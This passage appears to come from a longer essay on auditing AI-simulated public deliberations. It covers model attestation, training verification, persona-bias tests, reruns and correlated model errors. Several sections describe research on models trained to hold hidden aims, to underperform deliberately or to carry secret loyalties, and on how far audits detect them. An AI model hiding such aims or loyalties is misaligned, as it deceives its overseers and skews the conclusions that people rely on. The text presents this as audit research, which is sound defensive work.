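The disclosure test is whether the real farmer would still accept her counterpart's conclusion after learning what caused it, so someone first has to find the cause. An audit examines a model, its training or its records for hidden influences. An auditor would want to know whether the model is the one the operator declared, whether its training matches the declaration, whether it has a hidden aim, and whether it biases the people it simulates. That order makes sense because a clean result for one model means nothing if the operator ran another.

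### Is it the declared model?

Anyone who has the file of a model's weights can compute its digest, a short string that works as a cryptographic fingerprint. Changing a single weight gives a different digest. If the operator publishes the digest before the first run, a critic can later download the weights and confirm that they match. This check would expose any tuning done after the digest was published, but not earlier tuning or changes made to the activations while the model runs.

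Hardware attestation covers more of the levers. Some processors can run a program in an isolated region that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the hardware computes a digest of the program in that region and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider who trusts the manufacturer can then check which program is running on a remote computer.

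*Attestable Audit* (2026) extends this to secret weights. A public program runs the model, computes the digest of the weights and adds it to the signed statement, so outsiders can tell whether the weights have changed without seeing them. They could also tell if someone had added code that alters the activations, because the program's own digest would be different.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signature that ties each output to the weights, the inputs and the system prompt. In a deliberation, every speech by the simulated farmer could carry a signature covering its persona record, the shared prompt and the model. Outsiders could then confirm that the model had received exactly the published text, which they can't do from Grok's published prompts alone. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes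 attestation for the assessment of grant applications.

An attestation covers only what it measures. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that not every deployment measures the model file itself, and that users must still trust the hardware vendor. Signed receipts from a model service prove less. *AEX* (2026) describes a scheme for such receipts and states that they do not prove which weights produced an answer or that there were no hidden prompts. Even a complete attestation "proves code identity, not benignity" (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*), so a model that leaned towards animal rights from the start would still pass.

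Without attestation, outsiders can only send text to a service and study the replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. They collected answers to the same prompts from a service and from a trusted reference copy of the model, and measured how far apart the two sets were. Let k be the number of positions at which two answers contain the same token (a word or piece of a word), y and y′ answers from the reference copy, and z and z′ answers from the service. The distance is

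E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Suppose two answers from the reference copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from the reference copy matches one from the service at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the service ran the reference model unchanged, the distance would be about zero. To check whether chance could produce a distance of 6, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time.

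With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically caught altered versions of a model 77% of the time. It caught every swap for a different model, except within the Llama family, where it caught about three-quarters of swaps. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. That held even when the researchers tuned the model on code and tested it on continuing Wikipedia articles, so an auditor wouldn't need to guess what the tuning was about.

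In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. At the 5% false-alarm rate of their simulations, the test would flag only one or two of 31 services running Meta's weights unchanged. A difference isn't evidence of bad faith, though, since companies also alter models to save money.

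Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got weaker results from the same test, which caught low-precision copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Companies use such copies mainly to cut costs, so missing one matters less for steering than missing a model swap or a round of tuning. Cai and colleagues also found that a service's log probabilities, the scores it gives to possible next tokens, allow stronger checks than text alone. In March 2025 OpenAI offered log probabilities for the top 20 tokens at each position, while Anthropic offered none.

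An operator may not know which model it is running. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. The researchers tested 24 models sold by three of the resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% when bought from Google and about 37% through the resellers. They warn that a pass covers only the period tested, so an auditor would have to keep testing throughout the deliberation.

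Tests for swapped models can also miss changes to settings that matter in a debate. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged a different base model 78% of the time, but a small change in the same model's temperature only 8% of the time and a larger change 30% of the time. The test is designed to ignore temperature, because its purpose is to catch companies that sell a cheaper model under a better one's name. But in Okawa's formula, temperature can turn a slight shared leaning into near-unanimity. An auditor of a deliberation would need a stricter test, or an attestation that covers the settings.

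Statistical tests also need a trusted copy of the model for comparison. For a closed model, the only reference is the developer's own service, so a test can detect a dishonest reseller or a change over time, but not a developer who has always served something other than what it described.

### Was it trained as declared?

Knowing which model is in use doesn't reveal how it was trained. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that whoever trains a model should keep a log that others can check. The log contains copies of the weights saved at intervals and a record of the data the trainer used between them. A verifier picks an interval, repeats the training from the copy saved at its start, and checks that the result is close enough to the copy saved at its end.

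For large models this takes a lot of compute, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that commercial developers may not want to reveal their training records. It also notes that the first saved copy might already have been trained on private data, which even a perfect log of later training would not show. The compute and starting-point problems are smaller for the fine-tuning an operator does before a deliberation. The operator can start from a public model with a known digest, and a job like Taubenfeld and colleagues' political tuning is small enough for a verifier to repeat in full.

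*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two checks. In the first, the trainer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, and so can't pick one later to support a false account of the training. The second relies on the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen. If it shows no such improvement on the interviews the operator claims to have used, the claim is probably false. The checks caught every attack known from earlier work on training logs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol doesn't work when the data isn't fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own outputs.

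An operator with confidential data, such as interviews with source people, might prefer a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer commits to the data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the hidden data, such as how many interviews came from farmers. The survey describes these proofs of training as early prototypes.

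All these methods would catch an operator who secretly added political examples or removed some source people's interviews after promising to include them. They would not show that the declared data was harmless, so the secure code that made GPT-4o's simulated people more extreme would pass, as would number lists that carried another model's preferences. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification "hollow without credible claims about the data", and in a deliberation those claims would have to cover what the data does to the model as well as where it came from.

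Nor would a training log reveal the versions the operator trained and threw away.

### Does it carry a hidden aim?

A model can also have an aim that nobody declared. In a deliberation, such a model might make many simulated people a little more favourable to one company or government. To test whether auditors could find such an aim, researchers plant one in a model and ask others to look for it.

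Anthropic ran the best-known exercise in 2025. The researchers trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The model aimed to please the reward models, and the researchers then trained it not to reveal this. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams investigated without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the aim. In a second exercise in 2025, auditors tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on certain tests, and they classified only one correctly.

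Such exercises are hard to repeat because a team can't search for an aim it already knows. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely admitted to when asked. The investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows some of the results.

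| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus summaries and transcripts from an automated auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus answers whose opening words a second model had written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus messages the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
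| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue outside any conversation | 58.0% |

The three best tools used a second model to generate many varied inputs, and none needed access to the weights. Outside critics of a deliberation could therefore use these tools wherever the service lets them write part of the model's answer or send raw text. Tools that examine a model's activations helped with some versions of the model and hurt with others.

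The averages hide large differences between behaviours. One model strongly favoured animal welfare and withheld information from users who might harm animals, and ordinary chat exposed this in 60 of 64 attempts. Another expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version of that model, ordinary chat exposed the behaviour in one of 16 attempts, while the best tools exposed it in 15. A leaning that appears only when simulated people discuss a particular question might be just as easy to miss, so auditors should use the deliberation's own questions and briefings.

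These success rates probably overstate the auditors' ability. The investigator knew that every model had something to find, and it was not penalised for wrong guesses. An auditor who brought ten suspicions to a commissioning body would raise at least nine false alarms if the model had a single hidden behaviour, and ten if it had none. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that their results depended heavily on how they had trained the models. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51% for the easiest type of model to 22% for the hardest, and nobody knows which type a real case would resemble. They tested the models only as assistants, not when simulating people.

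A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation while appearing to work normally. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, called for researchers to build test models with such loyalties and measure how well existing defences detect them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, did this with three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and found that some concealed changes may escape testing by conversation.

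Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets for how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three with the highest rating was planted. These numbers are small, and the planted conversations encouraged extreme and harmful acts, which are easier to notice than a mild preference in a debate about values. Even so, the results give a commissioning body good reason to demand the tuning data as well as access to the finished model.

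Auditors did slightly better when they knew whom the model favoured. Auditors of a simulated deliberation could start with the parties able to steer it, such as the developer, the operator and the commissioning body, and check whether the simulated people treat those parties' interests differently from anyone else's.

### Comparing the model before and after tuning

If an auditor has both the base model and the tuned one, the search becomes narrower, because only the differences need explaining. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores the two models give to each possible next token. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

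Δ(v, x) = score from the tuned model − score from the base model

They run both models on the first 30 tokens of about a thousand ordinary web pages. At every position they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then count which tokens appear on these lists most often. A model tuned on cake recipes may give "cake" a higher score even in a text about banking, although it would never write the word there.

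The method worked on a public copy of the Anthropic exercise. The top tokens, which included "chocolate" and the names of several programming languages, pointed to at least a third of the 52 planted beliefs, even though the model had learned to hide them. Different reading material exposed different beliefs. With Spanish texts, for example, the top tokens included words for colours, which matched a planted belief about answers in Spanish. An auditor of simulated deliberators should therefore include their briefings and transcripts in the reading material.

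A list of words shows the subject of the tuning but not how it changed the model's views. If "calf" and "suffering" rose after tuning, the model might have become more sympathetic to animals or more dismissive of them, or it might simply have learned from the declared interviews with dairy farmers. The auditor would have to question the model to find out. The method also requires both models' scores for every token, which most outsiders can't get when the model is closed.

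Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, present a simpler alternative in which a language model reads the two versions' answers and describes how they differ. This did about as well as a method that uses an interpretability tool to break text down into features, and its descriptions were usually more general. The simpler approach needs only text, so a critic could use it on any tuned model that the operator lets outsiders question.

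Other methods compare the activations inside both models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, searched for directions in the activations that changed between the two versions. They tested ten tuned models, including examples of emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, and found directions that caused the new behaviour. An auditor might use this method to find side effects of tuning that even an honest operator had missed. However, the tested models had at most nine billion parameters, and an operator would probably choose a much larger one.

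Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on artificial data in which the comparison tool itself created part of the apparent difference between two models. Kocher and colleagues cite an argument that models tuned on one narrow subject are unrealistically easy to detect. Researchers have measured the methods in incompatible ways, so it is hard to say which is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that one method's scores come from detecting hidden triggers in single inputs, while another's come from grading descriptions of a whole model.

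The most important gap for a deliberation is that the comparison treats the base model as neutral. If all the simulated people drift towards a default that the base model already had, the comparison will not detect this, because tuning did not introduce it. The audit covers whoever tuned the model, but not the base model's developer or whoever chose it.

### Does it tilt the people it simulates?

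A model could pass all these audits and still distort a deliberation, because most of them test the assistant rather than the people it plays. The tests below examine the simulated people or the default they may drift towards.

| Test | What the tester needs | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the model with no persona | Permission to send it text | A default that differs from the declared one or moved during tuning | Changes that appear only in simulated people |
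| Swap the personas and keep the arguments | Persona records and a fixed transcript | Personas that the model's default overrides | A bias in the choice of arguments |
| Mirror the issue | Control of the questions and briefings | A habit of agreeing, or different standards for each side | A consistent leaning |
| Compare with human deliberation | A real deliberative poll on the subject | The combined effect of model, prompts and briefings | Subjects and lengths of debate that no human panel has covered |

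The easiest test is to question the model without a persona, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did to measure the default agent's views. An auditor can ask both the base model and the tuned one the deliberation's questions, and the difference in their answers shows how far tuning moved the default. A good result is only weak reassurance, though, because Costa and Vicente found that tuning can make simulated people more extreme while the model's own moral scores stay high.

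The persona swap targets the simulated people directly. The auditor takes one transcript, keeps every argument in it, and changes only who is listening. Suppose the simulated farmer starts at 2 on a ten-point scale of support for legal standing and ends at 5, while a simulated animal rights campaigner who hears the same speeches starts at 9 and ends at 7.8. In the toy model of drift, where a view settles at wp + (1 − w)d, the two results together give both unknowns:

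w = (7.8 − 5) / (9 − 2) = 0.4

d = (5 − 0.4 × 2) / (1 − 0.4) = 7

So the persona records keep 40% of their influence, and both people are moving towards 7. The model may default to 7, or the arguments may be good enough to bring any reasonable person there. The auditor can check by replaying the test with an irrelevant text, such as one about gardening. If both people still move towards 7, the arguments aren't the cause.

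Wali and Tayyab, who used irrelevant briefings in this way, also swapped the party label in their personas and left the other twelve attributes alone. The swap changed the shift in hostility by 0.38 points for personas with a Democrat's demographic profile, but by only 0.13 for those with a Republican's. An operator who assumed that party labels affect all personas equally would have a panel in which some members were much more caricatured than others.

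Wali and Tayyab also asked the simulated partisans the same questions about their own party, and each model's shift reversed direction. GPT-5.1's partisans became 1.09 points less critical on the ten-point scale, and Gemini's became 0.42 points more critical. They conclude that the models were relying on stereotypes of partisans instead of reasoning from the briefing, but acknowledge that behaviour alone can't show what happened inside the models.

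An auditor can separate a leaning on an issue from a reaction to the wording by asking for support for a proposal and, in a separate run, for its opposite. If the simulated farmer gives 7 out of 10 to "animals should have legal standing" and 5 to "animals should not have legal standing", the two answers add up to 12 instead of 10. The extra two points suggest that a habit of agreeing adds about one point to each answer, so the corrected support is 6. Brockers and colleagues found such a habit in one of their models.

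The auditor can also reverse the order of the two sides in the briefing, or swap the groups involved. Mayne and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they swapped the sexes in a road dilemma. The auditor could replace cows with horses in the simulated farmer's briefing and see whether the same argument still persuades the farmer. But a model that consistently favoured animals would pass, since it would give the same answer in every version.

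Of these tests, only comparison with human deliberation has an outside standard. Wali and Tayyab propose that the operator run a small deliberative poll with real people on the subject, then simulate matching people with the same briefing and compare how opinions change. The operator rejects the model if its simulated opinions move in the opposite direction from the real ones on questions about group identity. If they move in the right direction but too far, the operator scales the changes down. The operator also checks different types of question separately, because a model can match people on policy but fail to match their attitudes towards each other, as GPT-5.1 did.

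The scaling step is the weakest part. If simulated people change their minds five times as much as real ones, dividing by five corrects the average change but not the reasons for it, and it gives the operator another number to choose. The comparison also measures only how much each person's opinion changed after the briefing and ignores where it began. On one question about the opposing party, real voters started at 7.67 and GPT-5.1's simulated voters at 4.47. A model could pass the test for changes and still get the final opinions wrong because its simulated voters started in the wrong place.

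Any of these results would apply only to the exact model tested. *Attestable Audit* suggests a way to show which model a result came from. An auditing program tests the secret weights inside protected hardware and issues a certificate linking the score to the weights' digest. The paper's example tests resistance to prompt injection, in which hostile text hijacks a model, but the program could run a persona-swap test instead. The certificate would also have to cover the prompts and the discussion rules, since Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues found that changing one rule had a large effect on one model and none on another.

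## What would an independent rerun show, and what would it miss?

An independent rerun repeats the deliberation to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Unlike an auditor, a critic can do this without knowing what to look for. A matching result proves different things depending on what the critic kept the same. An exact replay uses the same weights, prompts and random seeds. A cross-model rerun keeps the personas and rules but changes the underlying model. In a rerun by rival parties, people who want different conclusions each choose their own model and settings.

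### Replaying the same run

An exact replay sounds easy, because a random seed fixes the choices that a model makes at random. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls only this part of the variation. The rest comes from arithmetic. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of adding matters:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A company that serves a model processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers, so other users' traffic can change a reply.

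*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers sent Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always took its most likely next token. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

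Without such a fix, two of these replies would match at most 8% of the time. In a debate the differences would grow, because each later speaker would respond to a slightly different transcript.

Other engineers soon built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for serving models. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes enforcing exact repeatability only for requests that need it, such as safety audits. Neither approach removes differences between types of chip. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of addition in the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic. Those layers then gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips. The researchers ran small models on one chip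 at a time, and the parts they did not rewrite could still give different results on different chips.

Cooper and colleagues also describe a simpler problem. Llama 3.2's standard prompt includes the current date, and when their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts produced different replies on different chips. A critic rerunning a deliberation from last year would need every such detail.

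*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact reproducibility as an engineering problem that people can solve with enough resources. That seems right if the operator plans for it and uses a downloadable model. With a closed model, only the developer could replay the run.

A critic can also avoid the problem of small differences spreading. The record contains the input to every speech, so the critic can feed each input to the model separately and compare the result with the published speech. If an operator had altered 1% of the speeches, checking 300 at random would catch at least one with probability

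1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the critic has confirmed that the weights are the declared ones, a match shows that the record is authentic. It does not show that the record is unbiased, because a model tuned to favour animals would replay its speeches just as faithfully. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) makes the same point about research in general, that a rigged set-up can look reproducible when someone reruns it on the same model. A rerun also would not reveal whether the operator had tried a hundred seeds and published the most convenient result. Drawing the seed in public after the settings are final would prevent this.

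### Changing the model

A rerun on different models shows how far the conclusion depends on the model. But a new language model also changes the simulated person, unlike a new program for running a brain emulation. The critic should therefore note every simulated person's opinion before the debate starts. If the simulated farmer's opinion already differs between models, that difference comes from how each model produced her from her record.

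An independent rerun that changes the model has to keep everything else the same, which is hard. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, reviewed 28 published simulations and asked whether someone else could rebuild each one from the paper and its linked files. For 77% of them, that person would have had to guess how the program assembled prompts and interpreted replies. No paper fully specified its main call to the model.

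Downes and colleagues then rebuilt one of the better-documented simulations with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The simulation's 24 agents earn points by choosing the same letter as their partner, and the original instructions tell the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. In the rebuilt version, 7 of 20 runs settled on the letter that agents individually favoured. When the researchers had the model answer as the player instead, all 20 did. Changing five other details made no difference detectable in 20 runs.

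A critic who overlooked that one instruction would have blamed the change of model for a difference caused by the change of prompt. The operator should therefore publish its code and exact prompts. But a critic who reuses the code also copies its mistakes, so at least one rerun should start from the written description.

If a rerun faithfully copies the original setup and the models still disagree over many runs, the choice of model affects the outcome. Agreement is harder to interpret, since all six models in the nuclear debate agreed with each other but contradicted the real panel.

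### Why models agree

Models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared wrong answers from hundreds of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, but also among more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure, so waiting for better models may not solve this problem.

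Some agreement happens by chance, so these agreement rates are not correlations. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the gaps between the models' ratings and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

Open-ended answers are also alike, though researchers disagree about how much. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and scored how close the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models scored 0.71 to 0.82 on average, while unrelated answers scored 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request share a subject even when their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. Pairs in the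 original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some similarity remains beyond the shared subject. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave the question open.

The evidence on values is more directly relevant. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had five American and five Chinese models choose between actions in 3,000 everyday dilemmas. Each action expressed one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. The researchers counted how often each model favoured each value and compared the profiles. The correlation was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models, but it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98 among 47 people.

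This contrast exaggerates the difference. Each person answered about 107 questions and most models answered 75,000, so some of the human spread is noise. Two models with the same overall profile can also disagree about particular cases, like those in Madur's scenarios. The models' average profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the human average, so what they share may be the ordinary human view, but a simulated farmer should reason like the farmer, not like the average person.

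*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which compared the morals that models and people drew from stories, reports that models over-represented widely shared values and under-represented contested ones. A conclusion could therefore hold across models because it avoids contested values. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites the related problem that, within a single panel, simulated philosophers' answers to different questions are too closely correlated. Fifty matching verdicts on related questions may therefore provide much less evidence than fifty independent ones.

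Some studies have found more variety among models. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, reports that models rely on different moral foundations (broad categories of moral concern) and that the differences grow with capability. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports that models given the same expert personas rarely gave similar answers to security surveys. The models also did not fully reproduce their own answers, so much of that disagreement looks like noise. Noise is less dangerous than a shared leaning because it cancels out over many runs.

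### How much ten models are worth

Correlation reduces the value of extra models, just as it did for teachers with similar leanings. If the errors of any two of n equally reliable models have correlation r, their average is only as precise as the average of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent results. With ten models and r = 0.6, this is 10/6.4, or about 1.6. As n grows, the value approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.6 no number of models is worth more than about 1.7.

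| Number of models | r = 0.1 | r = 0.34 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The middle column uses a measured value. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, reports an error correlation of 0.34 between models from different families and 0.53 within a family. Its panel of 21 judges was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

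In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and wrong on 29 of those. Kohli calculates that unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time if the models had erred independently.

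*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended this to 32 models. The panel was still worth only about two judges by Kohli's measure, and between 2.3 and 3.8 when measured by how well it matched the spread of human answers. Replacing at most two members of a small panel made its errors 25% to 56% more diverse and slightly raised its accuracy. The models removed were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. A critic choosing models for a rerun should therefore choose ones that make different mistakes, even if some are less accurate.

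In the farmer's case, suppose each independent result in favour of legal standing triples the odds that honest reflection supports it. Starting from even odds, ten such results would give odds of 59,049 to 1. Ten favourable results correlated at r = 0.6 would give only about 5.6 to 1, which is useful evidence but leaves plenty of room for doubt.

The true r for a question about values is unknown. The published estimates come from tasks where researchers could compare a model with human labels, but nobody knows the correct answer to a question about values. A critic could estimate r from models' errors in predicting source people's survey answers, though errors after a long debate might be more closely correlated. The formula also ignores any leaning that all models share equally, which averaging would not remove.

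### Letting rivals run it

An operator who picks the model, prompts and voting rule can choose all three to favour one party. To test for this, a farmers' union and an animal rights group could each simulate the same source people deliberating on the same question, using its own choice of model and settings. If the union's run also favoured legal standing, that would be stronger evidence than another run by the animal rights group, because the union had reason to choose settings that favoured a different result.

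Rivals will often disagree even when both act in good faith. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents tested the same hypothesis on the same data and reached sharply different conclusions, depending on their persona and model. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes how this happens. Agents with opposing beliefs about immigration tried different analyses, then preferred to report the ones that suited their beliefs. When two of them found nearly the same negative link between immigration and support for welfare, one treated it as an effect of immigration and the other as a difference between countries that the analysis needed to correct for.

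Two opposite verdicts therefore mainly show that the settings allow both. The parties can learn more by running the simulation with each other's choices. The figures in this invented example are the share of runs that favour legal standing.

| | Union's model | Campaigners' model |
|---|---|---|
| Union's prompts and rules | 30% | 70% |
| Campaigners' prompts and rules | 40% | 80% |

The model accounts for 40 points of the gap between the two parties, and the prompts and rules account for 10, so the dispute should be about the model.

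This kind of rerun misses any bias that suits both sides, or that neither cares about. The union and the campaigners might both choose settings that give little weight to people who will live centuries from now, and no one involved would object. The parties may also have only a few capable models to choose from, and if those models share a bias, the rivalry between the parties won't remove it.

### When the reruns disagree

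A majority vote among models is an unreliable way to settle a disagreement because their errors are correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

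Asking another model to decide between the reruns would be no better. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model weighing outside answers gives more weight to errors that resemble its own. The deciding model would tend to favor whichever rerun shared its leaning.

The operator should instead report which conclusions hold across models and which don't. Suppose five models each run the farmer's panel 20 times. If, in at least 80% of every model's runs, the panel concludes that farms should reduce animals' suffering, the report can list that conclusion as stable. If support for legal standing ranges from 15% of runs with one model to 85% with another, the report should list it as disputed and give both figures. The operator has to publish the 80% threshold beforehand, since choosing it afterwards would let them decide which conclusions count as stable.

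Disputed conclusions should go back to the people who were simulated. The real farmer could read the best arguments from the runs that favoured legal standing and from those that opposed it, and learn which models produced each. She could then decide for herself or ask for more arguments. If she rejected a conclusion, that wouldn't show that someone had steered it, but where the models disagree, their output can't settle the question for her.

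A random sample of the stable conclusions should also go back to the people being simulated for review, because a leaning shared by the models would make a conclusion look stable. The operator should publish the arguments behind rare conclusions too, since a view that only one model reached might be a mistake or a good idea that the other models' habits kept them from finding.

### A full protocol

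A commissioning body that wanted to use all these checks could require the following steps.

1. The operator publishes the code, exact prompts, stopping rule, voting rule and test for stability, along with digests of the persona records. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds that such a plan should name the model version, the planned robustness checks and the limits of the claims the operator will make.
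2. Someone independent draws the random seeds in public.
3. The operator runs the deliberation on several models at the same time, chosen for having different errors. Running them later is risky because, as *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes, deployed models can change without any announcement.
4. An outside body keeps every run, including failed ones, and compares the number with an independent record of the computing that the operator used.
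5. Critics replay a random sample of speeches exactly.
6. Rival parties run their own versions and each other's.
7. Panels of real people discuss some of the same questions with the same briefings.
8. The source people receive the disputed conclusions and a sample of the stable ones.

Publishing the settings does not stop an operator from testing them privately beforehand. Thomas and colleagues propose publishing the settings with a rule for choosing a model, then using the first model released afterwards that fits the rule. The operator can't test the settings on that model before publishing them because it isn't available yet.

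They tested this with 11 set-ups on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models had to spot AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available, so finding a sizeable share was a false result. About 73% of the set-ups that produced a false result on one model did not do so on the next release. The researchers then registered their plan in March 2026 and waited for the first eligible release, which was Grok 4.20. Six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false result on the previous model did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

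The remedy works because rigged settings often exploit the quirks of one model. It would do little about a leaning that all models share. A developer running its own deliberation might also already have the next model. The operator would have to commit to a model before testing how well it represents the source people, so the rule should cover what happens if the model proves unsuitable.

### What a very long deliberation would cost

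Rerunning a short simulation takes little compute. Downes and colleagues tested eight versions of their game, running each 20 times, in about 32,000 calls to the model. A deliberation on humanity's values would need many more calls.

For a rough estimate, suppose 1,000 simulated people each speak once per round, a speech costs ten cents, and a round takes 30 seconds. The price is invented, but it has to cover reading a long persona record and a summary of the debate. The second column assumes one round for each day of a ten-thousand-year reflection.

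| | 1,000 rounds | 3.65 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches in one run | 1 million | 3.65 billion |
| Cost of one run | $100,000 | $365 million |
| Time for one run | 8 hours | 3.5 years |
| Cost of 100 runs (five models, 20 runs each) | $10 million | $36.5 billion |

Extra computers would speed up an exact replay, since critics can check separate speeches at the same time, but they would not speed up a cross-model rerun much, because each round depends on the one before. A critic who began a cross-model rerun after the operator had finished would need another three and a half years.

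A shortened rerun would miss some of the underlying model's effect. If the model's default position pulls on the simulated people only weakly in each round, a short pilot would barely show it. Restarting the debate partway through on a second model would also understate the gap between models. Suppose the first model's default is 3, the second's is 7, and each round closes 1% of the remaining distance between a persona's position and the default. After 1,000 rounds, full runs on the two models would end about four points apart. If the second model instead took over after round 900 of the first model's run, the gap at round 1,000 would be only about 2.5 points, because the persona would start the last 100 rounds near 3.

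Human panels can't follow a debate of that length. Huang and colleagues paid about $1,300 for 55 people to complete a two-hour questionnaire, and even a weekend of moderated discussion would cost far more per person. Panels could still join at chosen points, for example by hearing the arguments from round 500 and voting on them. If panelists consistently found arguments weak that had convinced their simulated counterparts, the operator would have reason to stop and look for the cause before paying for the remaining rounds.

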